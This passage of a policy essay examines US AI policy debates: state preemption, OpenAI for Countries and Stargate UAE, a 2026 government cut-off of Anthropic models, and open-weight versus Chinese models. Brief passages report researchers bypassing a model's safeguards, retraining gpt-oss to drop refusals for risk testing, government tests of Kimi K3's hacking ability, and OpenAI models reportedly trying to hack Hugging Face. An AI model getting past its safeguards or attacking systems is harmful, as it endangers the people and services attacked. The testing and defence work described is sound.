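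Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it was well known. It also found that the word "safety" had almost disappeared, with one use each by OpenAI and Google and none by Meta. This slightly undercounts OpenAI, whose paper uses the word three times, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute.

### Delay, power and permits

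The case for preemption is better than Lehane's version of it. A frontier lab trains one model and sells it across the country. It cannot easily make one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there. If two states require different tests or reports, the lab has to do both. Business Roundtable told the White House that companies had already had this problem with state privacy laws. Much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size, so start-ups suffer most. Meanwhile, a Chinese lab that posts its model online may have no American office for a state to fine. If the American lead is only several months, as Anthropic estimated in 2026, a three-month delay would use up much of it.

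Neither Lehane nor Google estimates how much state rules would cost or how much delay they would cause. Lehane's 781 items were bills, and most bills never become law. California's governor had already vetoed the one he names, SB 1047, in September 2024.

Chinese companies also face regulatory delays. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, with security assessments before a model's public release. Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. The process later became quicker, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Regulators had also dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, apparently to help the industry. Chinese developers therefore answer to a national regulator whose procedures they can learn. That comparison supports having one national set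 of rules in America instead of fifty state ones, but it doesn't support having no rules. On this point Google's proposal is easier to defend than OpenAI's, because Google accepts some binding federal rules on particular uses of AI, while OpenAI offers a voluntary scheme.

The argument about electricity is stronger. Google calls a possible shortage of new power "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term, and cites a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more in 2026 than in 2024. Anthropic asked for 50 extra gigawatts in the United States alone by 2027, which *Anthropic’s submission to the White House’s RFI on AI policy*, a summary posted on a forum, puts at about 4% of the country's generating capacity. Both companies have an interest in this as large buyers of electricity, but they agreed on it while disagreeing about most other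 things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, agreed too. In *OpenAI #11*, he called Lehane's paper "corporate jingoistic propaganda" but still backed faster approval of power lines and zones with easier permits. He rejected the tax incentives, arguing that private companies would gladly invest once they could get permits.

Mowshowitz also backed Lehane's idea of digitising old government records, but asked whether the government would then hide them from China. If everyone can read them, they give American companies no advantage.

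Permits for power lines have little to do with rules on AI models. A government could approve transmission lines in two years and still require labs to test their models for dangerous abilities. Lehane put preemption and infrastructure in one package, but the good evidence for infrastructure doesn't support preemption.

### The charge of neo-mercantilism

One reply to Lehane came from the Internet Governance Project, a research group led by the scholar Milton Mueller that defends an open internet. It called OpenAI's approach neo-mercantilist, meaning that it uses trade to build up the power of the state and asks the state to protect a national champion in return. The group wrote that when OpenAI talks about alignment with democratic values, it means "using our product". It also compared OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI, which includes a free market, with the company's proposals to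 restrict Chinese competition and keep Chinese models out of data centres in friendly countries.

The group's larger fear was for digital technology in general. DeepSeek was the third Chinese company to get this treatment, after Huawei and TikTok. If any contact with Chinese technology is a security threat, the same reasoning applies to home routers, laptops, phone apps and cars. The group thought it ironic that OpenAI used the Chinese threat to argue against state regulation, because treating AI as a geopolitical contest encourages governments to regulate it more.

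Anthropic's submission supports that last point, since it used the same contest with China to argue for government testing and tighter chip rules. The slide towards restricting everything is harder to establish. Three cases in a row suggest a habit, but the group does not explain why governments would stop distinguishing a telephone network from a toy. OpenAI could also be hypocritical about free markets and still be right that fifty sets of state rules would slow American labs.

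### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He says this makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and winning brings more security than careless deployment destroys. He thinks all three are false.

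Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence that a lead in AI is unlikely to last. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in a public ranking based on users' preferences, and by February 2025 the lead had shrunk to 1.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Knowledge spreads as developers publish models, researchers change jobs, and costs fall. On this view, a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

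Part of that convergence comes from the tests themselves, because two models that both approach full marks can't have very different scores. More importantly, a short lead can last. If Chinese labs always need six months to match the best American model, and American labs keep improving at the same pace, America stays six months ahead. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Amodei expects this of powerful AI, so the figures on convergence can't show whether the sacrifice is rational.

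On whether rules slow companies down, Abiri draws mostly on other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" where firms could try out new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorisation by 40%.
- The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress funded the regulator better and set deadlines.
- California's rules on car emissions helped to create Tesla.

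He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but they meant growth in digital assets, not AI. He concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

These cases show that good regulation is quicker than bad regulation, but not that it is quicker than no regulation, because the drug regulator was speeding up its own reviews and the sandbox relieved firms of a slow procedure. Lehane's proposal includes a similar sandbox for start-ups. Abiri says little about the burden of fifty different sets of rules, and his praise for clear, predictable procedures could be used to argue for a single federal law instead. His evidence does weaken the broader claim that any safety rule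 would let China win the race.

His security argument is the most persuasive of the three. He borrows a timetable of risks from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, the dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. The remedies he describes require legislation, and they include labels showing where a video came from and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Over the next one to three years, AI might help more people make biological weapons, which calls for testing models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Later, people may be unable to control or recall AI systems. In each case, being ahead of China does not protect Americans from a dangerous American model.

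Lehane wanted liability protection for companies in his scheme. Google wanted developers not to be held responsible for customers' misuse, because a developer often cannot see what its customers are doing. But a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, and the threat of a lawsuit is one reason to test thoroughly.

Abiri's case has two weaknesses. First, American rules do not bind Chinese labs, and Anthropic's test of R1 suggests that someone refused help by an American model could get it from a Chinese one. Domestic safeguards therefore reduce the danger but do not remove it, though the reduction is still worth something if American models are the most capable. Second, Abiri is careless with some of his evidence. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 "leaked within days", but Meta published them itself, and the sources he cites concern two earlier Llama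 models.

He also oversimplifies the opposing side. Lehane and Google both wanted the government to evaluate frontier models, as long as participation was voluntary, and Anthropic wanted more testing than already existed. The disagreement in 2025 was over whether anyone could compel a lab to act on the results.

### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI has since changed how it presents its policies. It published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026 and a policy agenda in June. The April title reuses a phrase of Altman's that Lehane had also used, and it names no rival. The change is clearest on the company's website. OpenAI (2025) summarised Lehane's proposals there for the public in one page that mentioned the PRC four times. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy*, which was on the site in September 2026, does not mention China.

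The newer page lists the safety, security and accountability of frontier models first among its priorities, followed by the safety of young users. OpenAI still calls frontier safety a matter of national security there, but names no enemy. In 2025 Lehane wanted exemptions from environmental review so that data centres could get power sooner, but OpenAI now says it should develop infrastructure "in partnership with the communities it serves". Lehane used the word "democratic" to set American AI apart from China's, while the newer page uses "democratization" to mean resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", who could include AI companies.

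This is partly because Lehane was writing for the Trump White House, while the newer page is for anyone who wonders what OpenAI stands for. The page doesn't mention state laws, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has given up on preemption. It also lists lobbying among the company's methods, and OpenAI's lobbyists may tell members of Congress something different from what is on the website.

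## Selling AI infrastructure abroad as democratic AI

Lehane's March 2025 paper described a market of countries that would prefer "democratic rails". On 7 May OpenAI launched a programme to sell to them, OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). The programme extended Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI had announced in January with Oracle, SoftBank and President Trump. OpenAI wanted to begin with ten countries or regions. *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Altman told a Senate committee on 8 May that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips up to services like ChatGPT.

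### What a partner gets and what it pays

OpenAI offers to help a partner country build a data centre on its own territory, so that its data can stay there. It also offers a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, meant especially for health care and education, and puts its own money, alongside local money, into a national start-up fund. In return, the partner helps pay for the data centre, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), and invests in expanding Stargate, including its sites in the United States.

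OpenAI's launch announcement left unclear who would own the data centres that partners host, but OpenAI clearly keeps control over which of its models run there. In a May 2025 security note, it wrote that nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It also wrote that it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, and that some advanced models might be too risky for some sites.

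OpenAI explained "democratic" mostly by repeating Lehane's principles of user freedom, limits on governments and free competition. Neither the announcement nor the security note makes these principles conditions for partner governments. The note is fairly specific about staff access, cryptography and physical protection, but it doesn't require partner countries to hold elections. Its three "overarching principles" concern OpenAI's and America's position: keeping the technological lead, building a coalition behind American-built AI, and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in the United States.

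OpenAI's first partner for a Stargate project abroad was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Several other early partners are democracies. OpenAI announced Stargate projects in Norway in July 2025 and in Britain that September, and a letter of intent for one in Argentina in October. The Norwegian plan started at 230 megawatts, and the Argentine one could reach 500, half the size of the Emirati project.

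### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest outside the United States. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and said that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. OpenAI described the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships".

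G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the campus. Its controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42 is building the $30 billion cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The other partners are Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres.

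Little of this exists yet. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October 2026 that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus, to start operating by the end of the year. The war that began in February 2026 may change the later phases considerably. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the Emirati authorities to spread the later phases over several sites, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

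The chips needed American licences until July 2026, when the Commerce Department changed the rules. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported the change as a boost to relations between two allies. The terms, from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), differ by buyer:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
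|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Not needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027; after that, only if they have become American companies or won a new approval |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Needed, but the department intends to "favorably review" applications |
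| Other companies | Needed, unless the department approves them |

Lehane had wanted easier access to chips for countries that committed to democratic AI principles, but the Commerce Department asked for no such commitment when it eased export controls for the UAE. It justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its trade and investment, and its efforts to stop sensitive technology from leaking. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that Emirati government bodies now also appear to qualify for American cybersecurity products under an exception previously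 closed to them, a side effect the department did not publicize.

The rule's treatment of MGX drew the most criticism. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Washington also had military reasons to reward the UAE, so the investment doesn't prove that MGX received a favour.

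Critics object that OpenAI is selling democratic AI to an absolute monarchy. OpenAI's principles oppose governments using AI to amass control, but the country's national security adviser controls the company building the data centre. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quotes, warned when the programme began that working with states "raises serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands".

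OpenAI's general reply is that the alternative is China. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that he wanted as much of it as possible to choose democratic AI. The UAE deal gives this argument some support, because the Emiratis agreed to give up their AI ties with China. But China was never likely to build a campus of the same size in Abu Dhabi, because it is short of advanced chips. If Washington had refused, the UAE would probably have ended up with a smaller or later data centre, perhaps running free Chinese models. Keeping China out may still be a good enough reason to make the sale, but it doesn't make the result democratic, because Emiratis gain no more say over their government or its AI.

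### Anthropic and Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with Amodei's earlier insistence that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an ethical reversal, since Anthropic had previously opposed taking money from authoritarian governments.

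Amodei's position is more consistent than that suggests, because in the same message he said he wanted purely financial investment and still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. Anthropic then accepted Gulf investment, naming the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion funding round of September 2025 and MGX among the leaders of its $30 billion round in February 2026.

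If computing power determines who holds power, as Amodei argues, then a Gulf government with shares in Anthropic is less dangerous than one with a gigawatt of chips on its territory. The government could seize a data centre, but a minority stake would not let it take Anthropic's models. But part of Anthropic's profits will now go to governments of the kind it warns about, and a company that expects to need more capital has a reason to avoid offending its investors.

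### Why sellers want dependence and buyers fear it

The general argument for exporting AI infrastructure is that it gives the supplier influence. Once a country has built its data centres around one supplier's chips, its engineers learn that supplier's software and its companies write programs for it. Switching becomes expensive, and the supplier gains a large say over technical standards. Huawei is the usual example. Many countries bought its telephone equipment because it was good and cheap, and those that later came to see it as a security risk found that removing it was slow. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove it from their 5G networks but gave them until 2027.

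American politicians of both parties accept this reasoning. At the hearing where Altman testified, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wanted other countries to "buy American". The Democrat Maria Cantwell called for a "tech NATO" of five advanced democracies that would set the rules and tell others whom to buy from. The Trump administration has since set up a federal programme to promote AI exports. It also leads Pax Silica, an alliance to secure chip supplies and counter China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and, since February 2026, India.

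But Hendrix argues that if Huawei's customers came to depend on Beijing, OpenAI's will come to depend on Washington. He also asks why anyone should expect democratic AI from a country whose own democracy is faltering. He quotes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who accuses American technology companies of supporting Trump and thereby helping to unravel an international order based on law and democracy. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, fears that "two hegemons" will each control part of the world.

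### The order of June 2026

The danger of depending on Washington was mostly theoretical for a year, until June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

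The cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responds that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The White House was not persuaded, and a senior official described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

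The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government expanded early access to future models. Before the controls were lifted, some American organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 again, but foreign partners had not.

Foreign politicians reacted within hours. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Rennolds' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) collected responses from across Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that if France does not control the models and computing power of its infrastructure, others can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces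 minister, noted that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

Not everyone saw the order as a "kill switch". *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats it as a security problem that needed better governance rather than a weapon against Europe. This is probably right about Washington's motives, because the order also cut off Americans and ended once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. The disruption was also limited, since it lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But a hospital that loses a model suffers the same harm whether or not Washington intended it. Anthropic was not the only company affected, as the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model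 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

A local data centre would not have helped. The order applied to foreigners wherever they were, and OpenAI's security terms leave it in control of its models in every partner's data centre. If OpenAI had received the same order, it would presumably have had to block Emirati users from models running in Abu Dhabi. Their data would have stayed in the country, so OpenAI for Countries offers a kind of sovereignty, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer can keep using the model. The UAE also depends on Washington for its chips, since the approval for G42 expires in April 2027.

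The critics are therefore right about dependence, but refusing OpenAI's offer would not end it. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package meant to attract €422 billion in investment over ten years and triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not settled how to pay for the package, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

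European researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University doubts that Europe should try to match American frontier models and favors building smaller ones that need less power. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that digital sovereignty does not have to mean self-sufficiency. Carney's advice to keep more than one option costs less than building a rival industry and is less risky than trusting a single supplier, but it would not have helped much if the order had covered every American lab.

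### What "democratic" means in these offers

In practice, "democratic" mostly means American. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasts America's democratic AI with China's "autocratic version", and the security note refers to "U.S.-built democratic AI". That meaning fits every OpenAI project, whoever the buyer is. Under this usage, G42 could count as democratic by becoming an American company before April 2027, even if the way Abu Dhabi is governed didn't change. If American democracy weakened, as Schaake fears, the same AI would presumably become less democratic.

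OpenAI's first partner was the UAE, which is not a democracy, so "democratic" in "democratic AI" cannot refer to the buyer's government. Norway and Britain would qualify, but they were already democracies before OpenAI arrived.

OpenAI could make a better case from how its models behave. If ChatGPT answered questions about the ruling family as frankly in Abu Dhabi as in Boston, and refused to help the police draw up lists of dissidents, it would help people who have few other protections. OpenAI has enough control over its models to insist on this. However, it has also promised to adapt ChatGPT to each country's culture, and a government might call censorship a cultural norm. Researchers could check whether ChatGPT is equally frank in both countries by asking the American and Emirati versions the same political questions. This would not show what the Emirati state does without OpenAI, because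 Emirati agencies can now import advanced chips without a licence and run any open-weight model on them.

The last possible meaning of "democratic" is that the public controls the system. This is closest to the word's ordinary meaning, but it describes what OpenAI is selling least well. Emiratis cannot vote out the people who signed the deal. The June order came from an elected government, but the foreigners it cut off cannot vote in American elections. Even Americans had little control over the order, since it reached Anthropic as a letter without a detailed explanation. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a fair and transparent process for this. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions public control only once, where it says the company is "excited to collaborate on future directions for global democratic input to shape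 AI".

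## Open-weight models as American and democratic values

A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer or Washington later decides, so open weights avoid the danger that the June 2026 order exposed. Meta and OpenAI argue that publishing weights also serves the United States. They say that developers like models they can use for free and modify, that the models most developers build on become a standard, and that the country supplying the standard gains influence and spreads its values. They warn that this standard will be Chinese if American companies don't publish their weights.

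### Meta and Llama

Zuckerberg made this case in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied the largest model in Meta's open-weight Llama family. He argued against closing American models to keep them from China. China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive, he reasoned, so China would get the models anyway, while start-ups and universities would lose access. But publishing a model gives it to every Chinese lab on the first day, without the effort and risk of failure that theft involves. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, does not rely on selling access to models.

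In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an older Llama model to develop applications for the military. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them in China. Days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Gizmodo described this as a shift away from Meta's own policy. Clegg said Lockheed Martin was already generating code with Llama and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan military operations.

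Clegg predicted that a global standard for open models would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", as Linux and Android had in software. He wanted it to rest on democratic values, but didn't explain how those values would get into a model or stay there. Linux is a weak precedent because its use around the world hasn't spread the values of Finland, where a student wrote the first version. Android fits better, though much of Google's influence over it comes from the app store and services that Google keeps closed.

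Meta made the same point more aggressively in its March 2025 submission, warning that a standard set by Chinese companies would end up "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". Platformer noted that Meta left out the Chinese military's use of Llama. By July, Zuckerberg was less sure about openness. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he wanted Meta to be careful about what it published because of the risks from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

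### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI took up the argument a week later, on 5 August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models, and could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needed 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

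OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) calls AI models "a form of soft power" and argues that free ones would give "swing states" a reason to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. OpenAI added gpt-oss to what it offers governments through OpenAI for Countries. In Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025), Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an American open stack "based on democratic values".

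A country that worries about being cut off would be better served by gpt-oss than by a hosted model. But OpenAI gives up the control it would need to keep the model democratic. A ministry could retrain gpt-oss to praise the ruling family and run it on its own machines without telling OpenAI.

### Zuckerberg's return to open weights

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone*, where he also objected to delaying American releases. He wants the world's leading AI systems to "encode our values" and thinks the best way to achieve this is to distribute them widely. He supports export controls on chips but opposes restricting foreign open models because that would leave Americans with worse AI to choose from. He asks for looser rules on training data and distillation to help American open models catch up.

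Zuckerberg also objects in the essay to companies building their own values into AI. He argues that people disagree about what is good, so an agent should share its user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits. This is hard to reconcile with encoding American values, since such a model would adopt a Chinese official's values as readily as an American's. Zuckerberg could reply that letting people direct their own AI is itself the American value, as Lehane did when he listed user freedom among his democratic principles. That reply holds for an agent that Meta runs for an individual, but an open-weight model is controlled by whoever runs it, who may be an employer or a censor.

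Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a group of models designed to run on a laptop. According to Axios, Meta also promised to publish a version of a more substantial model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks.

### The security case against open weights

Amodei is the best-known opponent of this view among the labs, though he doesn't want a ban. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to more powerful ones because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw the weights. When Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to all customers. A developer that had published the weights could have released a corrected version, but anyone could have kept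 using the old one.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open models. Within days, OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open models. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but that the US needed a national framework for testing new models quickly. OpenAI had not explained how openness would work within that framework.

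*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt. Soon afterward, The Decoder reported that OpenAI models had tried to hack into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and that Hugging Face had used open-weight models to help fend them off.

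Zuckerberg extends this to superintelligence, arguing that one person with a superhuman AI hacker could break into almost anything, but that all systems would become safer if everyone had one. Amodei thinks the opposite may be true in biology at least, because an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. Both could be right, because a software company can send out a fix within hours. Zuckerberg would deal with biological risk by controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. However, a change of strategy would come too late for models whose weights are already public.

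Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. It retrained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data so that it would no longer refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI found that even the retrained versions stayed below the capability level it classes as high risk, and three outside groups reviewed the method. Amodei wants similar testing for every sufficiently capable model. The results support the release of gpt-oss, but a stronger model could fail the same test.

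An earlier worry was that American open models would strengthen China, and the main evidence for it is Chinese military use of Llama. Amodei now gives this worry little weight because he most fears a Chinese model that Beijing might train in secret and give only to the army and the security services. An American open release can also add little to China's abilities if China already has better open models. Amodei also does not want to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who misuse them.

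### Kimi K3 and the Chinese lead

China has better open-weight models than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, whose chip estimates Anthropic used, called K3 the best open-weight model and probably China's most capable model of any kind. The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling American models to build it. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times that of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download K3, but running it takes specialised data-centre chips, almost all of which are American. Moonshot's own service charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is more than some versions of OpenAI's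 and Anthropic's flagship models cost.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of success. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

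The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one out of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it a way in.

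K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the gap between what an ordinary criminal can get from K3 and from the American models is smaller than the scores suggest. McGuire puts K3 about six months behind American models in hacking. If open models keep that distance, anything the best closed models can do now will be available without safeguards in about half a year. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reported in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AISI had found earlier in the year that open models' lag was shrinking.

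Chinese open models are also the most widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. In February 2026, 70% of new adapted versions were based on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

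The gap has probably widened since. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, cites Hugging Face's count of about 2 billion downloads in 2026 for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million.

Downloads are a poor measure of influence. Automated software tests can fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that serves a model to millions of people may count as a single download. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than K3. Lambert also campaigns for more American investment in open models, which gives him a reason to stress the Chinese lead. But the OpenRouter figures, which measure actual use, also show a Chinese lead. The US does better among large models. Compared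 with other models of their size, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, and DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly. Developers are evidently willing to use American open models when good ones exist.

American labs have published few open-weight models. Anthropic has published none, Google publishes the smaller Gemma models but not Gemini, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was weaker than the best models it was selling at the time. Meta came closest to opening a frontier model with its promise about Muse Spark 1.2. Nvidia, which gains from open models because people need chips to run them, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI also publish weights, but their models are not at the frontier. The labs hold back their best models for commercial as well as safety reasons, since giving a model away makes it harder to recover the cost of training it. American researchers have come to rely on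 Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Political values in the weights

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for leading open models "founded on American values". Models differ politically, most clearly in what they censor. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They were more censored than the American models even in English, which suggests that their developers trained them to avoid these subjects and that learning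 from a censored Chinese internet was not the only cause.

Models' differences of opinion are subtler. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked Western and Chinese models to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Western and Chinese models differed over people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But the same model also gave different judgements in Chinese and English, and Western models differed from one another over inequality and inclusion.

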